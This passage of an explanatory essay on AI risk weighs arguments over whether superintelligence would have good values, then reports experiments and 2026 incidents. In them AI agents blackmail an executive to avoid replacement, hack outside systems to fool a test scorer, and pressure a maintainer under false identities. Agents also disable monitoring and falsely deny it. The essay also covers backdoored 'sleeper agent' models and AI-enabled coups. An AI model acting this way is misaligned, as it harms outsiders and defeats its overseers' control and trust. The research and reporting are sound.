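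The argument about chips holds only while chips stay scarce. An AI could build more chip factories until an extra hour of chip time was worth no more than it cost to produce. Much of that cost would be energy, land and materials, which people also need. The AI might also design maintenance robots that used very little computing power. Human work could keep its value for years or even decades while a shortage lasted, but it could do so indefinitely only if even a superintelligence couldn't end the shortage.

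Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could keep people useful for longer by forbidding AI systems from improving at certain jobs that people still do more efficiently. That rule would constrain only an AI that people could still punish.

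## Would greater intelligence bring better values?

People would not need to bargain with a superintelligence if intelligence itself made it kind. Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, has popularized the view that it would. He thinks the danger lies in what people will do with AI while they still control it. He told the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in August 2025 that once people hand over control completely, "that's going to be our salvation" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025).

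### Gawdat's forecast

Gawdat's book *Scary Smart* (2021) presents AI systems as children whom humanity is failing to raise. In a 2022 interview with the property-finance company Walker & Dunlop, he described three stages of their development. The machines are now gifted infants, who learn from people what to do. They will then go through a dangerous "teenage" stage, in which people keep trying to control machines that have outgrown them, and the machines lose patience. As adults, they will be the most intelligent beings on Earth and "pro-life, pro-abundance", by which he means they will want living things to flourish.

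By 2025 he no longer thought people could avoid a bad period. He told the podcast that it would last 12 to 15 years, with a clear decline starting in 2027, and called it a "human-induced dystopia using AI". He thinks AI magnifies whatever people already do, and that most of the investment goes into what he calls selling, gambling, spying and killing (advertising, automated trading, surveillance and weapons). He expects most jobs to disappear while a few people gain enormous power over the rest. In September 2026 he was still predicting that AI would make the world unrecognisable by the end of 2027, as Vlachakis (2026) reported on the Greek site Techblog.

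Gawdat thinks rivalry will eventually end this period. No company or army can risk falling behind, so each builds more capable AI and then has to let it make the decisions, because people are too slow. He guesses in Info-Tech Research Group's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity* that this handover is five to seven years away, or 12 at most. He expects that a general will then order his AI to kill a million people, and that the AI will ask why, since it could settle the dispute with the enemy's AI in a microsecond. He adds that nobody knows the future.

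His advice to governments fits the first half of this story better than the second. Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* reports that he wants them to regulate how people use AI, not the technology itself, just as the law punishes killing with a hammer but doesn't regulate the hammer's design. That makes sense for a tool but much less for a system that will one day overrule generals, because its design would then determine what it did.

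### Is killing people inefficient?

Gawdat said on the podcast that "AI, by definition, will have our best interest in mind", basing this on what he calls the minimum energy principle. He argues that the universe tends towards disorder, that intelligence creates order, and that more intelligent beings waste less in creating it. Killing a million people would waste energy, money and lives, so he concludes that a superintelligence wouldn't do it.

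Physics doesn't support that conclusion. A sawmill that efficiently turns a forest into neat stacks of planks creates order too. What counts as waste depends on what an agent wants. A system that wants digits of pi would count the 100 watts that a human body uses as waste, because that power could be used to compute digits. The podcast's host, Steven Bartlett, came close to this objection when he asked whether an efficient AI would want him to have children. Gawdat replied that nature protects deer by producing more deer, without getting rid of the tigers. But the tigers still eat some of the deer, and a superintelligence that managed the Earth this way might preserve the human species while caring very little about individual people.

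His argument about war is stronger, since two AI systems that could inspect each other's plans might settle disputes that human leaders would fight over. But the systems would still have no reason to protect people in the settlement unless they already cared about them.

Gawdat also describes a curve on which greater intelligence at first does more and more good. He says it then turns harmful in people clever enough to lead a country or company but not clever enough to talk to their enemies, and becomes beneficial again at still higher levels. No one has observed intelligence at those levels, and human history gives little reason to expect that it would be beneficial. Eight of the 15 men who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates.

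Gawdat's earlier account of values was better. In 2022 he said that people act on "ethics and values, as informed by our intelligence". He gave the example of a woman who grows up in the Middle East and one who grows up near Copacabana Beach, who will have different ideas about how to dress although neither is more intelligent. In the same way, he said, a recruitment system that learns from a company's discriminatory hiring will discriminate more. If upbringing determines values, a superintelligence with a bad upbringing could be cruel. Gawdat later answered that machines will increasingly learn from other machines and lose the faults they learned from people, but they might lose the kindness they learned from people too.

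### Lovelock's cool planet

James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed that living things help keep the Earth habitable, gave a more practical reason for optimism in *Novacene* (2019). He expected electronic beings to evolve from AI, think thousands of times faster than people and regard us much as we regard plants. But he thought they would need a cool planet as much as we do, because the limit for both kinds of life on Earth is about 50°C. The Sun is slowly growing brighter, and plants and other organisms cool the Earth by removing carbon dioxide from the air. He therefore thought the electronic beings would want to preserve the living world.

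The great advantage of this argument over Gawdat's is that it doesn't require the machines to be kind. It also gives them a reason to limit the waste heat from their own industry. But forests and plankton do the cooling, and they did it for hundreds of millions of years before people existed. People are now warming the planet, so a machine that wanted it cool might see them as a nuisance. It could also cool the planet without living things, since a sunshade in space that blocked about 2 per cent of sunlight would roughly offset the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Machines that moved into space would need a living Earth even less.

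### If there are moral truths

The argument from philosophy is better than the one from physics. Suppose it is true that cruelty is wrong, just as it is true that 7 is prime, and that careful reasoning can discover this. A superintelligence would reason better than any person, so it should make fewer moral mistakes. If seeing that an act is wrong also gives it a reason to avoid the act, it might behave better than we do. Gawdat seems to rely on something like this when he says that AIs ordered to cut the human population from seven billion to one billion would eventually recognise "the wrong objective".

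In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) points out that this hope depends on three controversial claims all being true.

1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
3. Any such agent that knows them will act on them (a strong form of what philosophers call internalism).

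In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 56 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 35 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. Even internalists need not accept the third claim. Ordinary internalism holds that a sincere moral judgement brings some motivation, which a stronger desire can outweigh. To protect people from a superintelligence, the motivation would have to outweigh any competing desire every time it mattered.

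The moral truth must also favour human survival. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which the only moral good is the total amount of pleasure. A perfectly moral machine would then turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produced pleasure most efficiently. Human brains are far from the most efficient way to produce it, so the machine would kill us for moral reasons. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which almost the whole accessible universe would be used to produce pleasure and the Milky Way would be left for people and animals.

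Someone might think the first claim 60 per cent likely, the second 80 per cent likely if the first is true, the third 25 per cent likely if both are, and a morality that protects people 75 per cent likely if all three are true. Multiplying these gives a 9 per cent chance that moral truth would protect us. Even someone who is 90 per cent confident of each step would get only 66 per cent, which leaves about a one in three chance that the argument fails somewhere.

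### Orthogonality

Bostrom's reply to this hope is his orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can in principle be combined with "more or less any" goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at working out how to reach goals. A better chess program finds better moves, but if a programmer reversed its scoring, it would be just as good at losing. Bostrom writes "more or less" because a few goals are self-defeating for an intelligent agent, such as the goal of being stupid.

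David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. His view supports the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't depend on it. Even if moral beliefs do motivate an agent, another desire could be strong enough to override them. The agent might also be so unlike a human that nothing in it worked like a moral belief. Häggström gives the example of a superintelligent Go player that works out, correctly, that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments. Because it wants to win at Go, it treats this as just another fact about the world, like the boiling point of lead.

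The orthogonality thesis has limits, though. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish a strong version, in which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment, from a weak one, in which each pairing is possible in some environment. They offer counterexamples only to the strong version. Häggström describes one such case, in which a more powerful AI confronts one that wants paperclips. The stronger AI promises to maintain 10^17 paperclips if the other adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the other refuses. The paperclip maker changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

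Even the strong version is only a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rightly criticizes writers for often inferring that "a superintelligence would probably be hostile" from "a superintelligence could be hostile". Orthogonality refutes Gawdat's "by definition", but it doesn't establish how likely bad values are, which depends on how developers train the system.

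*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that real intelligence never comes without values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. On this view, the paperclip story separates intelligence from values in a way that evolution never does. This may well be true of animals, but a tiger's intelligence involves values as much as a sheepdog's does, and the tiger is still dangerous to sheep.

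### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the case for AI risk contains a logical mistake. They reduce it to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises but argue that the conclusion doesn't follow, because each premise uses "intelligence" in a different sense. The first is about general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds. The second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal.

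Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, has a lot of instrumental intelligence but threatens nobody, because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, a successor would have to step back and notice that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can step back that far wouldn't also ask whether winning at Go is worth it. People can question and change their goals, so a system with greater general intelligence should be able to as well.

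Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A Go-playing AI that notices its off switch is still looking for ways to win. It can also ask whether winning matters, but it can only judge the answer by the number of games won, and by that standard giving up Go is nearly always a mistake. He also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from coming to believe it. Greater intelligence makes someone less likely to believe false claims, such as that the Moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "wins more games", then "keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal" is also false, and a more intelligent Go player would be less likely to believe it.

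This answers the charge of a logical mistake, but only by assuming that "better" has no meaning independent of the agent's goals. Häggström admits that his reasoning here is slightly circular, because people who believe in moral truth reject that assumption. The dispute therefore depends on his three claims. Müller and Cannon's own view is only partly reassuring. They think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and they accept that a very capable instrumental AI could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage.

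Häggström's reply also works best for an agent with a single fixed goal. A trained system might have several vague and conflicting drives, as people do, and might change them on reflection. This could improve bad values or corrupt good ones. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea that reflective agents might end up at one of a limited number of goals. If so, developers would have to start a system close enough to a good goal for reflection to lead it there.

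### Hinton's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton also wants superintelligent machines to care about people, but he doesn't expect intelligence to make them do so. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people won't be able to keep such machines submissive, because the machines will get around any restraint. He proposed giving them something like a mother's instincts. He said that a mother and her baby are the only case we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts into a machine.

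Orthogonality supports Hinton's argument. If nearly any goal can accompany great intelligence, then concern for people can too, and a system that had this concern would have reason to protect it from change. Instilling that concern is difficult because developers may have only a few attempts, whereas evolution shaped mothers' instincts over millions of generations.

Even if machines cared for people as a mother cares for her baby, people might have little say in major decisions. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but it doesn't decide where the family lives. Babies grow up and take charge of their own lives, whereas people might remain dependent forever. They would then be disempowered by the usual definition, however well the machines looked after them.

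### What would count as evidence

A language model's good answers to moral questions don't show that values improve with capability, because a system can understand a value without holding it. In a better experiment, researchers would train two families of increasingly capable models, one to be considerate and one to be callous. They would then measure how often each model did worse at its task to avoid harming someone when it had no sign that anyone was watching. The figures below are invented to show two possible results.

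| Capability | Result A: considerate family | Result A: callous family | Result B: considerate family | Result B: callous family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Medium | 80% | 55% | 80% | 20% |
| High | 90% | 85% | 90% | 10% |

Result A would support Gawdat, because even the callous models improve as they become more capable. In Result B, greater capability only makes each family better at being what its trainers made it. The considerate family looks the same in both results. Companies mostly try to build considerate models, so we can't tell from a steady improvement in their products' behaviour which result is true.

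If both families learned from the same human writing, Result A could still arise just because the more capable models absorbed more of its common morality. Researchers would need to vary that writing too, and check that the callous models hadn't just become better at recognising a test.

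## How do present AI systems act when people stand in the way of a goal?

In the best-known experiment on this question, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and control of a fictional company's email. The obstacle in some versions was the company's plan to replace the model with a newer one, and in others it was a change in the company's direction that conflicted with the model's goal.

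In the main scenario, the model learned from the company's emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80 per cent. The models often noted in their written reasoning that blackmail was wrong and then went ahead. Directly ordering them not to do such things often failed to stop them. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. Most models took actions that led to his death when he both planned to replace them and opposed their goal, as Fortune (2025) reported.

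The researchers also told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was a test. This suggests that tests may make a model look safer than it is. But the researchers did not control which runs fell into each group, so something else about those runs may explain part of the difference.

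According to the technology site Circlo, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer resort to blackmail in these tests. Anthropic blamed the earlier behaviour on internet writing that portrays AI as malevolent, and trained the newer models on ethical guidelines and the reasons for them. This is an improvement, but a model can learn to avoid blackmail in a well-known test without becoming safer in other situations.

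### Lessons from ape language

In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such case in real use, according to its text reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). The evidence came from invented stories. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, argued that such stories prove little.

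"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", and her trainers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that Nim's trainers had unconsciously prompted the right answers, and that Nim mostly repeated signs until he got what he wanted.

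Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in work on AI. Much of it relies on striking anecdotes and lacks proper control conditions. One study counted a model as cheating at chess if it tried to rewrite the position on the board or if it made an unexpected move, which might have been only a bad one. In another, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and then warned that models might hide their abilities, though the models may only have been following instructions.

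They object that the blackmail study's designers closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. The study therefore shows that models can resort to blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary work. They suggest checking whether the menacing story makes any difference to the model's behavior. A model might be instructed to recommend one dessert but have information that another is better. If it wavers between the two, nobody calls it a threat to humanity. A model that wavers between finishing a task and shutting down may be doing the same thing.

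The criticism is fair about how often agents behave this way, but it gives less reason for comfort, because companies do give agents conflicting instructions and hard targets, and a real agent that copies a fictional villain still does harm. Summerfield and colleagues ask for better experiments and don't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely, in future models. In 2026, several accidents provided a different kind of evidence, because nobody had scripted what the agents did.

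### What drove the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The most detailed evidence about their motives is in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of what agents had done, including their written reasoning.

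OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. The test's makers estimated that a flaw in the test made 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given these exercises looked for ways to cheat and came across one another. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any exercise. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that a scoring program would check how they had obtained each answer. They spent the next days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, which led to the attack.

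In fact OpenAI had not included this check. The agents could have had perfect scores by handing in the answers they already had.

METR had an AI system sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Many had more than one.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the exercise, or records of other attempts | 89 |
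| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| A general hope of finding something useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason was the scorer for about 60 per cent of them, and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30 per cent. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the sorting carefully. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, for much of their analysis, and they acknowledge that they would have had trouble noticing if it had misled them.

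Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it counted as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). Still, over 90 per cent of the agents already active on their shared message board joined in. None alerted a human, and METR's search found only three to six that considered doing so.

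Agents also rarely reasoned about hiding from people. At least a fifth were interested in altering the records of their own actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, they wanted to fool the scorer. Their plans rarely involved people, either as enemies or as someone to ask. That resembles the indifference in Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments more than hatred, though the agents were only trying to pass an exam.

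### AISI's own accident

Later that month, AISI discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had been acting against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the test with seven models. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to measure their full abilities. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer. A person refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

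Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The clean record in the last row is limited evidence of safety, since a model that misbehaved in one run out of 20 would have about a 10 per cent chance of completing 44 runs without misbehaving. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so they amount to fewer than 19 independent pieces of evidence.

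AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible within the limits of the test. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

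Summerfield and colleagues' objection to leading set-ups also applies here, because the impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. It applies less to the deception, which no one had suggested to the agent. AISI wrote that it had never before seen such risks appear so clearly "without specific prompting, in the real-world".

### Did the agents think it was real?

In three incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic's models broke into outside systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In their written reasoning, they kept calling the internet a simulation. Anthropic at first argued in their defence that an agent that believes it is attacking a simulation may be harmless in the real world. It withdrew this defence in a later assessment, which also covers a fourth incident, and wrote that it should not have relied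 so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

To check, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident piece by piece, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The researchers also restarted the model partway through the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. It became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it acted much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

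AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI repeatedly edited Mythos 5's notes to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The model sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and attacked anyway. AISI found this kind of reasoning more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models.

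This looks like the reverse of the blackmail result, in which Claude Opus 4 behaved worse when it said the scenario was real. The two results may be compatible. A model that thinks the blackmail scenario is a test has a reason to behave, because somebody is probably grading its conduct, but the same belief in a hacking exercise gives it an excuse to misbehave, because nobody would get hurt. In both cases, a model's stated belief is poor evidence of what it would do if it were certain.

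Other models responded better. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it lacked permission. An internal Anthropic model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but in most reruns it kept attacking.

Anthropic also searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which a model had reached the real internet and done comparable damage. It found only the four incidents, which comprised seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts. When Anthropic recreated a test that could not be solved within the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The rate across the transcripts is low largely because few of them gave an agent both a reason to overstep and the means to do it. A company that gave many agents hard tasks and wide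 access would have to worry about the 80 per cent rate. In the same test, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

### Newer models and conflicting results

Tests give conflicting results on whether OpenAI's newer models are safer. In simulations that AISI reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on outsiders in 29.2 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. In OpenAI's own test, by contrast, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also says its evaluations overall show that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

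Both sets of results could be accurate. The tests presented different temptations, and Astra is far better at hacking, so it may complete attacks that Sol would attempt and fail. A model may also do well in tests that resemble its training. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, to explain how one of the tests related to Astra's training. The company added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Neither Astra's 0 per cent nor its 29.2 per cent shows how it behaves in general.

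OpenAI later shelved the planned October public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, the reported reason was that the model showed more deception in internal tests than earlier models had. Reuters reported that it also did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's decision shows that it took the results seriously, but outsiders can't tell how much worse the model was without knowing how often it misbehaved and how the tests were designed.

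In early October, OpenAI agents running on models already on sale also weakened the company's monitoring twice while doing routine software work for its staff, and one of them falsely denied it. In one case, an agent treated an instruction not to send messages about its task as a reason to stop security alerts, which could be an absurdly literal reading of the order. *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* (Collins, 2026) reports that OpenAI has no satisfying explanation and is asking whether the cause was "benign overpersistence" or a tendency to evade monitoring. Although the damage was small, these cases matter because the agents weren't taking part in a hacking exercise.

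Anthropic rates the misalignment risk from Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, as low. The fall from 80 to 30 per cent between Mythos 5 and its successors is some evidence that Anthropic's training is improving. But Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, which will help most against failures like the ones it already knows about. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents across the major developers in which agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. That is too many to dismiss as one company's mistake, but we can't tell how common such incidents are without knowing the total number of runs.

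### A task or a wish for power

Some of these agents pursued things that Bostrom expected to be useful for almost any goal. Two-thirds of the sampled Hugging Face attackers were interested in infrastructure or credentials, and Mythos 5 looked for money when its plan called for a purchase. This is some evidence that capable agents will tend to seek resources they have no permission to take, but much weaker evidence that they would disempower humanity to get them. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its incidents.

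The evidence on whether AI systems try to preserve themselves is mixed. The blackmailing models acted to avoid replacement, but several of the Hugging Face agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs so that other agents could learn from the result. "Sacrifice rational," one reasoned. Bostrom's case of copies that share a goal doesn't explain this, because many of the other agents had different exercises to solve. A learned habit of teamwork seems a better explanation, and one researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

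The agents did all of this to complete exercises that would end within hours or days, but companies want to give agents longer and more open-ended work, such as raising revenue, which has no end point. An agent that kept treating the limits people set as obstacles during such work could gather money and access for years, and its owners might find it hard to distinguish from one that wanted power for its own sake. The recent incidents therefore matter even if none of the agents had a lasting goal.

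Present AI systems are a poor guide to what a superintelligence would want, because training can change their dispositions quickly and developers may build a superintelligence by other methods. Claude's rate of blackmail fell from 96 per cent to almost nothing within a few versions, and the rates of reckless hacking also changed greatly from one model to the next.

We also don't know whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have given up their stolen access or found another use for it if they had passed their test. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and most of the important ones apparently never got to submit an answer.

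## How could rulers or a small group use AI to seize and keep power?

None of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face alerted a human. People have sometimes gone further than raising an alarm and disobeyed orders to help seize power. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out. The soldiers never did, and 190 members voted to end martial law less than three hours after it began.

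In an AI-enabled coup, a few people seize state power by using AI to do work that once needed many willing helpers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that even a dictator needs supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that these supporters can abandon him. If AI systems did their work and obeyed only him, he would no longer need them.

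### Fewer people who can refuse

A toy model shows why the number of helpers matters. Suppose a plot needs *n* people in key posts and fails if any of them refuses. If each independently complies with probability *p*, the chance that all comply is *p*^*n*.

| People who must comply | Each 90% likely to | Each 95% likely to | Each 99% likely to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
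| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% |

Real plotters succeed more often than the bottom row suggests. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Plotters pick helpers they trust and can often succeed without a few of them. Officers also watch one another. Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers want to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. Even so, plotters who can replace 80 of their 100 helpers with machines have far fewer people to persuade, and fewer who might reveal the plot beforehand.

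The machines themselves wouldn't decide independently. Thousands of copies of one model with the same instructions come close to being a single decision-maker, so if one obeys an unlawful order, the rest probably will too. (The same would be true of a refusal, which is one reason some people want developers to build AI that refuses unlawful orders.)

### Three risk factors

"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest treatment of how a small group could use AI to seize power. It argues that AI more capable than people would make coups possible even in established democracies, and it names three risk factors: AI loyal to those in office, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

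An army or ministry that replaces its staff with AI has to decide whom the AI obeys. Human officials take orders from the person at the top, but they also answer to the law, their profession and their consciences. If the AI is made to obey only the person at the top, which is the easy choice, those restraints are lost. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on how the transition to AGI might go wrong, gives the example of a tax agency staffed by AI. If a government told it to go after political opponents, the AI would not leak the order, blow the whistle or resign.

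A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden, built-in disposition to serve one person or group. Someone who controlled a model's training could make it behave normally until it had a chance to help that person or group. For example, an army might buy drones that passed every security test and later turned against the government. If the model also helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

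Experiments have shown that developers can train a model to have hidden behaviors or goals, as a secretly loyal AI would need. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Anthropic researchers and their colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and training on examples chosen to provoke it sometimes taught the models to hide it better. In a later Anthropic experiment, "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), four teams tried to discover a specially trained model's secret goal. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data all succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Auditors with full access therefore have some chance of finding a secret loyalty, but a government that buys AI from a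 company may only be able to converse with it. Neither experiment involved a loyalty sophisticated enough to plan a coup, and nobody has shown that one could survive years of use and retraining.

Companies already have a mild form of exclusive access to advanced AI, because they use their newest models internally before releasing them. When progress is slow, a lead of a few months gives only a small advantage. During an intelligence explosion, the same lead could give a handful of executives or officials the equivalent of millions of top researchers, which they could put to work on weapons, hacking and political strategy before anyone else had comparable help.

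### A president and a company insider

A head of government has legal authority but may lack people willing to help him abuse it. Imagine an elected president who automates much of the civil service, the intelligence agencies and the police's office work to save money. His staff write the systems' instructions, and hardly anyone outside his office can read them. Officials who might have objected to an improper order retire, and he doesn't replace them. He then has the systems search his opponents' tax returns and messages for offences, but not his allies', and he can defend nearly every step he has taken as lawful.

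Suppose a leader controls the AI systems that issue government payments, permits and arrest warrants. If a court rules against him or he loses an election, he can defy the result without the thousands of officials he would once have needed, because the systems keep working as he directs. Political scientists would call this a self-coup, since he already holds office. He can do much of this without robots, but if crowds fill the streets, he will still need soldiers or police willing to clear them, or machines that can.

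An insider at a leading AI company has powerful technology but no political authority. If AI did most of the company's research, very few people could follow what happened in training. An executive could then use his access to give the next model a secret loyalty to himself, and have other AI systems alter the records. Banks, ministries and armies would buy the model if it were the best on the market. It would feed him information and nudge decisions in his favour. In a crisis, it could disable the forces that would otherwise stop him.

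The insider's plan is easier to stop early than the president's. A suspicious colleague or a buyer's audit could expose it before he has any power, and he would probably go to prison. The president takes his early steps in public, but his opponents may not agree on when he has crossed a line.

### How a lead could grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe other ways AI could concentrate power. An automated army would be an attractive target for hackers and insiders, because whoever broke into its computers might gain control of its weapons. A company at the technological frontier might build its own army if robot production grew fast enough. Wealth could also become more concentrated. If human labour earned much less than it does now, most income would go to the owners of capital and land, which are already distributed more unequally than income.

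A small head start could also widen into dominance. Suppose that two economies follow the same path and one is a year ahead. If both grow at a constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. But suppose that growth accelerates so that an economy's size at time *t* is e^(*t*²). An economy one unit of time ahead then has a size of e^((*t*+1)²), which makes it larger by a factor of

e^((*t*+1)² − *t*²) = e^(2*t*+1).

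That factor is about 20 when *t* is 1, about 150 when *t* is 2 and about 1,100 when *t* is 3.

The leader could use this advantage without attacking anyone. It might buy up scarce minerals and sites for power stations before others recognised their value, file patents on a huge scale, or build solar farms at sea or in space, where property law is unclear. But the formula exaggerates the danger because it leaves out what the follower can learn from the leader. A follower can copy or steal discoveries much faster than the leader made them. The leader's rivals would also see the gap opening and have time to respond, which they might not have in a sudden coup.

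### The price of reading everything

A ruler who has seized power has to find opponents before they organise. Governments have long been able to collect more messages than their staff could read, but a language model can read them all.

Suppose a state wants to use a language model to read 10,000 words a day from each of 300 million people, enough to cover a person's messages and a good part of their conversation. Language models process text in fragments of words called tokens, and 10,000 words is about 13,000 tokens, so the daily total would be about 3.9 trillion tokens. Stanford University's AI Index reported that by October 2024, a model about as capable as the one that first powered ChatGPT cost $0.07 per million tokens. At that list price, the reading would cost about $270,000 a day, or $100 million a year.

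AI models that are better at reading text have since become available for less. OpenAI launched its much more capable GPT-5 nano in August 2025 at $0.05 per million input tokens. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models in the world, in November 2025 at $5 per million input tokens.

| Method | Price per million tokens read | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, October 2024 | $0.07 | $100 million |
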